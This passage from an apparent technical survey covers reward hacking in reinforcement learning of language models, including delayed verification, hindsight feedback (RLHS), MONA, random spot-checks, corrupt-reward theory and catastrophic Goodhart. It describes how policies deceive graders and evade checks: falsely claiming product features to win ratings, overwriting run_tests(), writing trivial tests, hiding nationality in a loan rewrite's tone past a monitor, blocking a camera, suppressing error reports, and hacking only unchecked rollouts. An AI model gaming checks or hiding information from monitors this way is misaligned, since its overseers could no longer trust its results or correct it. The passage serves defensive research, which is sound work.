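| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Doubling S roughly halved the highest safe learning rate, which makes sense because the change in the policy depends on both the number of updates and their size. Among the runs that collapsed, a lower learning rate only postponed the collapse, and some runs improved for a while before it. A developer who tests a verification delay for 100 updates could therefore conclude too early that it is safe.

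The collapse times look suspiciously exact, partly because Song and colleagues could record a collapse only at multiples of S. They ran most settings with only one random seed, although three seeds for the larger model at S = 32 gave identical times. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the same pattern at S = 16 but took twice as long to collapse at a given learning rate, so the safe limits don't carry over directly between models.

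If the average age of the answers is what matters, as their mathematical model assumes, a check lasting 16 updates would resemble training at S = 32. At that setting, the larger Llama model stayed stable through runs of about 1,400 updates with a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, but collapsed at 1 × 10⁻⁷. These runs used GRPO with no extra correction for old data.

Shorter delays may do little harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, found that answers generated by the current policy and answers one update old passed equally often on problems of equal difficulty. The overall pass rates were 58.9% for current answers and 55.6% for those one update old, because harder problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy changes. *DORA* also estimates that the policy improved by only 0.113% per step, so answers three steps old should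 be at most 0.34% worse.

That evidence is about the quality of old answers, which is easier to preserve than the quality of the updates they produce, because even a correct old answer can get an extreme importance weight. The link with difficulty also suggests a risk for verification. If hard problems take longer to check, the first rewards to arrive will come mostly from easy ones.

Larger delays also caused problems for GRPO in other experiments. *BAPO* (2025) found that older data made training less stable and led to more clipped tokens. The policy's choices also lost variety faster, which left it less able to explore.

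Developers can reduce the damage from old answers in several ways. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AReaL, an asynchronous system that limits how old answers can get by controlling how many new ones it starts. AReaL also separates the policy that generated an answer from the one that anchors the clipping band, so an old answer doesn't force the current policy back towards an older one. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the limit on updates only for tokens whose probabilities have shifted unusually far, because a tight limit on every token would slow learning from reliable data.

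A long verification delay still has drawbacks. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the age an answer gains while the model is writing it from the age it gains while waiting in storage. A slow check increases the time in storage. A strict age limit then forces the system to wait or throw answers away, while a loose one lets older data into the updates.

### What theory says about delayed feedback

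Mathematicians have studied how much delay harms learning in a simpler setting, the bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses one of k options and receives a reward. Its regret after n rounds is the total reward it would have received by always choosing the best single option, minus the total it did receive.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the cost depends on where the rewards come from. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Delay then adds at most

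Σ Δ_i · E[G_i]

to the expected regret, where Δ_i is how much worse option i is than the best one on average, and G_i is the largest number of rewards for option i that are missing at any one time. If there are two options whose average rewards differ by 0.5, and every reward arrives 100 rounds late, the added regret is at most 50, whether the learner plays 1,000 rounds or a million.

The method keeps a separate queue of rewards for each option and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm, which runs as if there were no delay. The order of rewards within a queue doesn't matter because they all come from the same distribution. The delay hurts performance only when the method chooses an option again while its queue is empty.

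In an adversarial problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, so a reward from one round can't stand in for another. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the algorithm and leave each copy idle until its own reward arrives. If an ordinary algorithm has regret of at most f(n), and at most G rewards are ever missing at once, the bound becomes

(G + 1) · f(n / (G + 1))

For a typical f that grows with √n, handling a delay of 99 rounds takes 100 copies and multiplies the bound by 10. The extra regret allowed by the bound therefore keeps growing for as long as the learner plays. Joulani and colleagues believed the difference between added and multiplied regret was real, but they had proved only upper bounds for bandit problems.

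Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, improved the adversarial result. Apart from constant factors, their bound is

√(kn) + √(D · log k)

where D is the sum of all the delays, and it matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee. With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and a constant delay of 100, this comes to about 1,800. The older approach, combined with an algorithm whose regret is √(kn), gives about 3,200.

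The total delay can overstate how much the learner loses when a few rewards are extremely late. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) gives the example of a single reward that doesn't arrive until the end. In a game of 10,000 rounds with 10 options, that reward adds about 150 to the regret bound, although the learner would have lost at most 1 by ignoring the round. Zimmert and Seldin therefore give a version of the bound that leaves some rounds out of the total delay and adds 1 to the regret for each. A developer could likewise abandon checks that take far longer than the rest.

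Language-model training with a fixed scoring rule is closer to the stochastic case, which is encouraging. But the stochastic result assumes that the length of a delay doesn't depend on the outcome, and a careful reviewer will probably spend longer on a suspicious answer. A bandit learner also chooses among separate options, whereas each update to a language model changes its behaviour on many prompts. The theory doesn't predict the sudden collapses that Song and colleagues observed.

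### Judging advice after its consequences

Delaying credit helps only if the check uses better information than the original score. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one source of better information, the outcome of following a chatbot's advice.

The main task is set in an online shop, where a chatbot advises customers. For instance, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three televisions. Only the chatbot can see the list of their features. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation before finding out whether the advice was true, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that one of the televisions is 8K.

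In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result. The customer rates the conversation only after learning whether the television has 8K resolution. Because the consequences are simulated, training doesn't have to wait for them, which avoids most of the problem of old samples.

The argument for hindsight is that an immediate rating depends on the customer's beliefs about the product, which the chatbot can influence. The simulated product comes from a world model that doesn't take the conversation as input, so flattering descriptions can't improve it. An imperfect simulation can still help, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says.

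Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the customers and the consequences. They collected 10,000 training comparisons each for this task, restaurant recommendations and course advice. They then trained smaller Llama models with PPO and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

They measured a customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The customers' ratings also run from −1 to 1 in these results for Llama-2-7B:

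| Training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rating after simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, chatbot's own model simulates consequences | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate rating | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rating after simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings led to almost perfect customer satisfaction but very poor purchases. With hindsight feedback, the average customer was better off than if they had bought nothing, although the score of 0.18 was still far below the maximum of 1. Most of the benefit remained even when the chatbot's own seven-billion-parameter model ran the simulation.

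A study with 200 people supports the result. Each person talked to a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either immediate or hindsight ratings, and gave a rating from 1 to 5 before and after learning about the product:

| Measure | Immediate-rating chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
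| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most useful for a developer. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference.

Hindsight training on the shop task alone also seems to have made the model more truthful on other tasks. On a set of tests for false statements, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained with immediate ratings 0.43, and the hindsight version 0.50.

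The shop is an easy case for hindsight, though, because a purchase has one immediate result and the customer can tell whether it is good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. The experimenters also assigned participants their shopping requirements, and the answers were generated in advance. A developer with the full list of features could simply check the chatbot's claims against it. Hindsight would be more valuable where no such list exists, but also harder to simulate.

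It is also hard to choose how far ahead to simulate. If future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step and vary within a range of 1, stopping after N steps can change the estimated difference in return between two policies by up to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.1 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50. Short simulations can therefore miss most of the harm from advice whose effects come late.

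### Plans that aim at the later check

Rewarding later outcomes is also risky because a policy can take an early step that makes a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are necessary.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives each step credit only for its own reward. In state s, the policy learns the action a with the highest

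r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards from later steps too. MONA leaves them out, so an early action gains nothing by corrupting a later reward. The overseer has to do the planning ahead and mustn't base approval on what actually happened afterwards.

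Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the policy learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as several with the same expected output, which made the code easier to write. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the code that followed, so easy tests brought that step no extra reward. The policy trained with MONA got less proxy reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

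The second task was to judge invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The policy first rewrote each application without the nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the policy encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing identical finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one, and then used the tone to decide. The monitor for mentions of nationality found almost none. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the policy scored about as well as possible without that information.

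It is less clear that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the policy still hid nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before training.

The third task is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns a reward of 1, and the camera ends the episode when it records this. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn 2, minus a small penalty for each move. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned this hack, but the MONA agent didn't. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task, but a range of horizons still gave good performance without the hack. This is a favourable test, since the approval came from the value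 function of a policy that already behaved as intended.

Hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The policy learned to encode nationality in a way that influenced this copy. Although the policy couldn't coordinate with its own later training, it could still exploit a later step that never changed.

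For this reason, they disagree with the approach in *RLHS*. They regard telling users what they want to hear as a single-step hack, and would address it by helping the evaluator judge each answer rather than by revealing the answer's consequences.

The disagreement seems to depend on which signal the policy can corrupt more easily. In the shop, the chatbot can mislead a customer but can't change a television's resolution, so checking the outcome is safer. It isn't completely safe, because the chatbot still influences what the simulated customer buys. In the programming task, the policy writes the tests that produce the outcome, so approving each step is safer.

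An agent trained with MONA also misses plans that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat top Go player Lee Sedol. One of its winning moves at first looked like a mistake to experts, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

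MONA also doesn't stop hacks that need only one step. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a single answer contains both the wrong solution and the false test, so MONA would give it the same reward as ordinary training. A developer could divide the task into smaller steps, but would then have to judge each one.

### Which exploits a later check catches

Waiting removes an exploit's reward only if the later check doesn't share the weakness that the exploit used. Here is how this applies to several exploits:

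| Exploit | Later check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting run_tests() | Original tests on a separate machine | Caught |
| Writing trivial tests | The policy's own tests, run again | Rewarded again |
| Writing trivial tests | Good tests the policy hasn't seen | Caught if the code is wrong |
| Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | The same biased judge | Rewarded again |
| Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | A reliable laboratory result | Caught |
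| Copying a published bug fix | Original tests | Rewarded again, because the fix works |
| Hiding software errors | Number of errors users report | Rewarded again |

Delayed credit could make the last exploit, suppressing error messages, more common. A grader who reads the code straight away might notice the suppression, but one who waits for complaints would receive none for a month and conclude that the code works.

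### Checking only some of the rollouts

If each check is expensive, a developer can check a random fraction q of the rollouts and release the rest with their provisional scores. Suppose an undetected hack earns g and a caught one earns −P. A hack then earns

(1 − q) · g − q · P

on average. If honest work earns h on average, it pays better than hacking when

P > ((1 − q) · g − h) / q

With g = 1, q = 0.1 and h = 0.3, P has to exceed 6, so the penalty for a caught hack has to be more than six times the reward for an undetected one. This assumes that the check detects every hack. If it detects only half of them, q is effectively 0.05.

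A rare but heavy penalty also makes the rewards noisy. The variance of a hack's reward is q(1 − q)(g + P)², which becomes (g − h)² · (1 − q)/q when P is at its minimum. These are the results for g = 1 and h = 0.3:

| Share checked | Minimum penalty | Standard deviation of a hack's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 6 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 69 | 7.0 |

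If each hack has a 1% chance of being caught, a policy that hacks 100 times has a 37% chance of never being caught. Hacking may already be common by the time the first penalty arrives.

Group normalisation causes a more serious problem, because it limits how much a large penalty can count. Take the earlier group of eight answers, with two successes, two hacks and four failures. Successes and undetected hacks earn 1, failures earn 0, caught hacks earn −6, and the developer checks a tenth of all answers:

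| Hacks checked | Probability | Sum of the two hacks' advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | +2.00 |
| One | 18% | −1.95 |
| Both | 1% | −3.43 |

The average is +1.23, so the updates would favour hacking even though a hack earns only 0.3 on average, slightly less than the other six answers. Raising the penalty P doesn't solve this, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation, and the average stays near +1.18 however large P becomes. In this group, the developer would have to check about 26% of the answers before any penalty could discourage hacking on average.

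Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem. Each hack then has an average advantage of −0.025 when P is 6, and a larger penalty makes that average more negative. But the noise remains, and a single caught hack can dominate a batch.

A developer could avoid large penalties by training only on checked groups. Hacks would then get no reward, but at q = 0.1 only about 26 of every 256 rollouts would contribute to the update. The developer would have to generate ten times as many answers or accept slower learning.

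The policy also mustn't be able to predict which rollouts the developer will check, or it could learn to hack only the others. The same risk arises when a developer uses a detector to direct checks towards suspicious answers. If this lowers the checking rate from 10% to 5% for exploits that the detector misses, the penalty needed to deter them rises from 6 to 13.

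## What can be proved about learning from partly corrupt rewards

A developer who checks only some of the rollouts still trains on partly corrupt rewards. Theorists have studied how well any learner can do on such data, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the corruption.

### When a good state and a corrupt one look alike

Everitt and colleagues set out the basic model in their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and an intended reward R*(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s. A corrupt-reward decision process adds a corruption function C, which turns the intended reward into the proxy reward that the learner observes:

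R(s) = C_s(R*(s))

In most states C_s leaves the reward unchanged. When the house robot is in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor, C_s returns 1 whatever the intended reward R* is. The learner is given neither R* nor C, and its regret is how much less intended reward it collects than a policy chosen with knowledge of both.

If the intended reward function R* and the corruption function C can be any functions, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy. To prove this no-free-lunch result, Everitt and colleagues pair each world with a second one in which the intended reward of every state is 1 − R*(s) and the corruption function is changed to keep the proxy rewards the same. The learner behaves identically in both worlds because it observes the same things. Its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a higher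 reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other.

A task with two states shows the difficulty. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1, and the learner observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Four worlds fit these observations:

| Intended reward in state 1 | Intended reward in state 2 | Corrupt states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 0 | 0 | State 2 |
| 1 | 1 | State 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Both |

More visits don't help, because state 2 shows a 1 every time whether it is good or corrupt. Assuming that at most one state is corrupt rules out the last row. The learner still can't tell whether state 2 is good, but staying there is never worse than staying in state 1. If both states can be corrupt, state 2 may be the wrong choice.

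Two corrupt states are enough to mislead a learner in much larger tasks. Everitt and colleagues construct tasks with n states, none of them known to be safe, where the learner's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 with 100 states. The learner settles on the state that looks best, but its observations also fit a world where that state has the lowest intended reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. An agent that treats rewards only as evidence about R*, rather than trying to maximise them, does just as badly with almost any prior beliefs.

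### Observing a state from somewhere else

The learner can do better if it can observe a state's reward from a different state, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. Suppose the learner in the two-state task can observe both rewards from both states, and sees 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 each time. If the intended rewards were different, both states would have to be corrupting its observations. So if at most one state corrupts them, the learner knows that state 2 is good.

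Suppose the learner's observations are corrupt in at most q states. It can learn every state's intended reward if it can reach all the states and can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of those states give wrong observations, so the majority is right. The proof gives a finite limit on the expected learning time, but the limit is too large to be practical. With 25 states, 4 actions and trips between states that take up to 10 steps on average, it is about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps.

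Running the original tests on a separate machine meets the first condition in Wong and colleagues' coding task. A vote among reward models meets the second condition only if most of them avoid the error, and Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that every model in an ensemble rewarded.

Without such extra information, a learner can limit its losses by choosing at random among many high-reward states instead of going to the highest. Everitt and colleagues show that if q of N states are corrupt, this method, called quantilisation, can keep the average regret per step below

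1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

or about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt. The proof assumes that the learner can stay in any state it likes and that good states are plentiful, with at least half of them having an intended reward of 0.5 or more. In a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, ordinary Q-learning got an average intended reward of at most 0.03. Quantilising agents got 0.67 to 0.77 when the grid had four good tiles, but only 0.05 to 0.38 when it had one.

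### Averages that resist a bad reward

Other results assume that only some of the rewards for an action are corrupt, so that the learner can use the honest ones to limit the damage. Take ten rewards with a mean of 0.5, in this order: 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Now change the last one to 1,000:

| Estimate | Original rewards | One reward changed to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 100.45 |
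| Truncated mean, counting rewards above 10 as 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest reward | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Median of the means of successive pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ordinary mean is useless after the change, while the other three barely move.

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analysed such estimates for rewards that are honest but occasionally enormous. They assume that the average of |X|^(1+a) is at most u, where X is the reward and a is between 0 and 1. With a = 1, this means the variance is finite. Their truncated mean counts the t-th reward as 0 if its size exceeds

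(u · t / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+a))

so the limit rises as rewards accumulate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n rewards is too high by at most

4 · u^(1/(1+a)) · (log(1/δ) / n)^(a/(1+a))

and the same holds for being too low. When a = 1, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for rewards confined to a fixed range. When a = 0.5, it shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many rewards instead of four. Bubeck and colleagues also show that a bandit learner using these estimates has nearly the lowest regret possible.

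The rising limit helps with rare successes. The action that pays 100 with probability 0.05, which a fixed cap undervalued, has an average squared reward of 500. With u = 500 and δ = 0.01, the truncated mean leaves out any payoff of 100 among the first 92 rewards and counts any later one in full. If a scoring bug produces the 100, the learner also counts it in full after the first 92 rewards.

### Policy gradients with a share of corrupt episodes

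Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered a much more hostile setting in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. An adversary knows the task and the learning algorithm, watches each action, and can then replace the reward and the next state with anything. Its only restriction is that it can interfere in at most a share ε of the episodes.

No algorithm can fully overcome this, because for any algorithm there is a task where, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to get within ε / (2(1 − γ)) of the best possible return. The adversary causes this failure by making one task look like another that needs a different policy. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the unavoidable loss is up to ε/2 of that maximum.

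For their positive results, Zhang and colleagues assume that the expected return after an action is a linear function of known features of the state and action. They also assume a small set of actions, uncorrupted rewards with bounded variance, and starting states that cover the situations the best policy would visit. Their algorithm runs a batch of episodes, fits a linear model to the returns, and makes actions with higher predicted returns more likely. Corrupt rewards harm the policy by distorting the fitted model.

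If the corrupt rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the ordinary version of this algorithm already limits the loss to something proportional to √ε. For corrupt rewards of any size, the filtered policy gradient cleans each batch with a method called SEVER:

1. Fit the model to the episodes that remain.
2. Compute how strongly, and in which direction, each episode pulls on the fitted model. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most.
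3. Score each episode by how far its pull differs from the average in that direction, squared.
4. If the average score is higher than expected for clean data, remove the episodes above a random cut-off and start again. Otherwise, keep the model.

With enough episodes, the loss is then at most proportional to ε^(1/4), where ε is the corrupt share. This bound shrinks slowly as ε falls. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% divides √ε by 10 but ε^(1/4) by only about 3.

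The constants are also very large. For a task with a finite number of states and corrupt rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the loss is roughly √(|A| · κ · ε / (1 − γ)⁵), where |A| is the number of actions and κ is 1 when the starting states give ideal coverage. With four actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the limit is about 20,000, but the highest possible return is 100. The theorem therefore describes how the loss grows with ε but doesn't guarantee useful performance in a case like this.

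The algorithm did much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Zhang and colleagues built the filter into TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and tested it on six simulated robot tasks. In 1% of episodes, they reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. Ordinary TRPO failed completely, while the filtered version performed about as well as TRPO without corruption. With a multiplier of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with ordinary TRPO learned to run backwards.

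The filter found corrupt episodes more easily when the multiplier was larger. Small multipliers did little harm to ordinary TRPO in the hardest task, so missing them mattered less. But the share of corrupt episodes was fixed at 1%. A hack that earns an ordinary reward is similarly hard to filter out, and it can become much more common than that.

### Stronger guarantees since 2021

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) considers an adversary that can replace each reward with probability ε, where ε is below one half. Its algorithm takes a trimmed mean of the rewards for each state-action pair and rejects estimates outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. After T steps, the error in the estimated values is at most proportional to 1/√T + √ε. The paper also proves that no method can avoid the √ε term.

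The reason is closely related to the problem of rare successes. Suppose ε is 1% and the learner sees a reward of 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The true mean is 0.1 if the 10s are genuine and 0 if the adversary inserted them all. The data look the same either way, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. The gap between the two means, 0.1, is √ε, and the variance of the rewards is about 1 if the 10s are genuine. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) obtains the same √ε dependence for several agents learning from a fixed dataset of human judgements.

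*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) measures corruption by its total amount C over T rounds. Its learner runs several algorithms, each designed for a different guess at C, so it does not need C as an input. For tasks with a finite table of states, the learner's regret grows as √T + C, the best possible worst-case rate. If the adversary fully corrupts 1% of the rounds, the average regret per round approaches a level proportional to that fraction.

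### When hacks become the majority

All these guarantees, like MCVL's 2ε margin, require a limit on how wrong the learner's information can be. Reward hacking can break that limit because the corrupt rewards come from a particular behaviour, and the learner affects how often that behaviour occurs.

Maity and Mitra's method needs honest rewards for every action. In the coding task, a successful overwrite of run_tests() receives a reward of 3.5 every time, so the trimmed mean is also 3.5. For each round, Wei and colleagues count the largest corruption available anywhere in the task, even if the learner doesn't encounter it. A permanent exploit that gives the full reward for worthless work therefore makes C as large as T, and the guarantee no longer rules out total failure.

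The model of Zhang and colleagues fits better while hacking is rare, because only the episodes that contain a hack need to count as corrupt. But if each update multiplied the odds of hacking by 1.1, hacks would grow from 1% to 60% of rewarded samples in about 53 updates. Their average share over those updates would be only about 18%, but over the first 100 updates it would be about half.

To see how this affects trimming, take 100 rewarded samples at several stages. Honest successes earn 1, and hacks earn 10 because of a scoring bug. One rule removes the 10 highest and 10 lowest rewards, and a stricter rule removes 40 at each end:

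| Hacks among 100 samples | Kept after removing 10 at each end | Mean | Kept after removing 40 at each end | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 honest, 0 hacks | 1.0 | 20 honest, 0 hacks | 1.0 |
| 10 | 80 honest, 0 hacks | 1.0 | 20 honest, 0 hacks | 1.0 |
| 30 | 60 honest, 20 hacks | 3.3 | 20 honest, 0 hacks | 1.0 |
| 50 | 40 honest, 40 hacks | 5.5 | 10 honest, 10 hacks | 5.5 |
| 60 | 30 honest, 50 hacks | 6.6 | 0 honest, 20 hacks | 10.0 |

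The lighter rule starts to let hacks through once they exceed 10%. The stricter one works up to 40%, but at 60% it removes every honest success and keeps only hacks, because honest successes become the outliers once hacks are the majority.

Whether hacks actually spread like this depends on the kind of error. Suppose a wrong answer passes a test with probability ρ⁺ and a correct one fails with probability ρ⁻. The average rewards are then ρ⁺ and 1 − ρ⁻, which differ by

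J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the group mean removes ρ⁺, the chance that a test passes a wrong answer, and leaves a learning signal scaled by J, the chance that it passes a correct answer minus ρ⁺. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), wrong answers die out if J is positive, so test errors only slow learning down, but wrong answers take over if J is negative. If the tests pass 30% of wrong answers and fail 10% of correct ones, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and training should still succeed.

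However, using a single value of J assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. In the coding task, ordinary wrong answers fail, while answers that successfully overwrite the tests always pass. For the answers that overwrite the tests, ρ⁺ is 1 and J is at most 0, so correct answers have no advantage over them.

Training on naturally weak tests gives some evidence that the share of wrong answers that pass does not inevitably grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), this share stayed flat in two of three experimental families and fell slightly in the third. It also did not grow in a run of twice the length. Yet close to half of the mistaken reward went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand. A few tasks can therefore have serious loopholes even when the average is steady.

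A developer can't tell from the pass rate which case applies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the pass rate and the share of hacks among passing answers can rise together. If 40% of answers pass and 1% of those are hacks, 39.6% of all answers are correct. If the pass rate rises to 70% and the hacked share to 60%, the correct share falls to 28%.

### Why a drift penalty can also fail

With a drift penalty, training maximises

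E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where U is the proxy reward, π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write U as V + X, the intended reward plus an error. They show that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

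Suppose that under the reference policy, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. A new policy copies the reference policy but produces errors above some threshold t with probability 10/t:

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | Increase in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
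| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any proxy reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original policy. Rarer errors are larger, so a policy that favors them can raise the proxy reward by the same amount with a smaller change in behavior. As the errors get rarer, the penalty for diverging approaches zero. If the intended reward has light tails, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

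Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If the error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can make the intended reward as high as one likes if the intended reward has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and both have light tails.

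Independence is a strong assumption, because a grader may judge some kinds of answer less reliably than others. In one of their examples, the grader errs only on answers of middling quality, and its errors average zero. The highest scores still go mostly to middling answers, because large errors are more common than exceptional quality.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. Scores for typical chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest light tails, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible answers. The theorem shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, and training may not find them.

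Bounding the reward, as clipping does, rules out the catastrophic case, but a hack can still gain more reward than it loses to the KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy overwrites the tests in 1% of answers in the coding task. Raising this to 60% requires a KL divergence of about 2.1 and increases the average reward by about 1.15, given that a hack earns 3.5 and an honest attempt earns 1.55. The gain exceeds the penalty whenever β is below about 0.55. Raising an honest solution from 1% to 60% of answers would incur the same penalty.

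## False alarms, slower learning and lost rare successes

Any defence that withholds suspicious rewards will also withhold some rewards for legitimate successes. The harm depends more on which successes go unrewarded than on how many.

### Why most early flags are wrong

Take 1,000 rollouts that earned a high reward, 20 of which are hacks. A detector with 90% recall flags 18 of the hacks. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 legitimate successes, so 73% of its flags are wrong. Here is how the same detector does as hacking spreads:

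| Hacks among 1,000 rewarded rollouts | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 98% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

The flags are least reliable at the start, when stopping the hack would help most. Once half of the rewarded rollouts are hacks, 95% of the flags are correct, but the policy has already learned the exploit. The 50 hacks the detector misses at that point make up almost a tenth of the rewarded rollouts it lets through.

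Some real detectors would do worse. If 2% of rewarded rollouts were hacks, the Kimi K2.5 judge that Wong and colleagues tested on the coding task would be wrong about 73% of the time when it flagged a rollout. Their probe's flags would be wrong 90% of the time at its standard threshold and 96% at its loose one. These figures are rough because they use false-positive rates for all non-hacking answers, including failed ones, and the rates for successful ones alone could differ.

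A detector can be worth using even when a high share of its flags are wrong. In the example with 20 hacks, the developer gives up 5% of the legitimate successes to remove 90% of the hacks. Losing those 49 successes will hardly affect a policy that solves these problems often. Wong and colleagues may have been able to recommend high recall despite many false positives because their model already solved about 20% of the coding problems before training. The tradeoff is much worse on problems that the policy almost never solves.

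### Which successes a detector flags

Suppose 960 of the 980 legitimate successes are routine and 20 are first solutions to hard problems. If the detector flags 33 of the routine successes and 16 of the first solutions, its false-positive rate is still 5%, but it flags 80% of the first solutions and only 3.4% of the routine ones.

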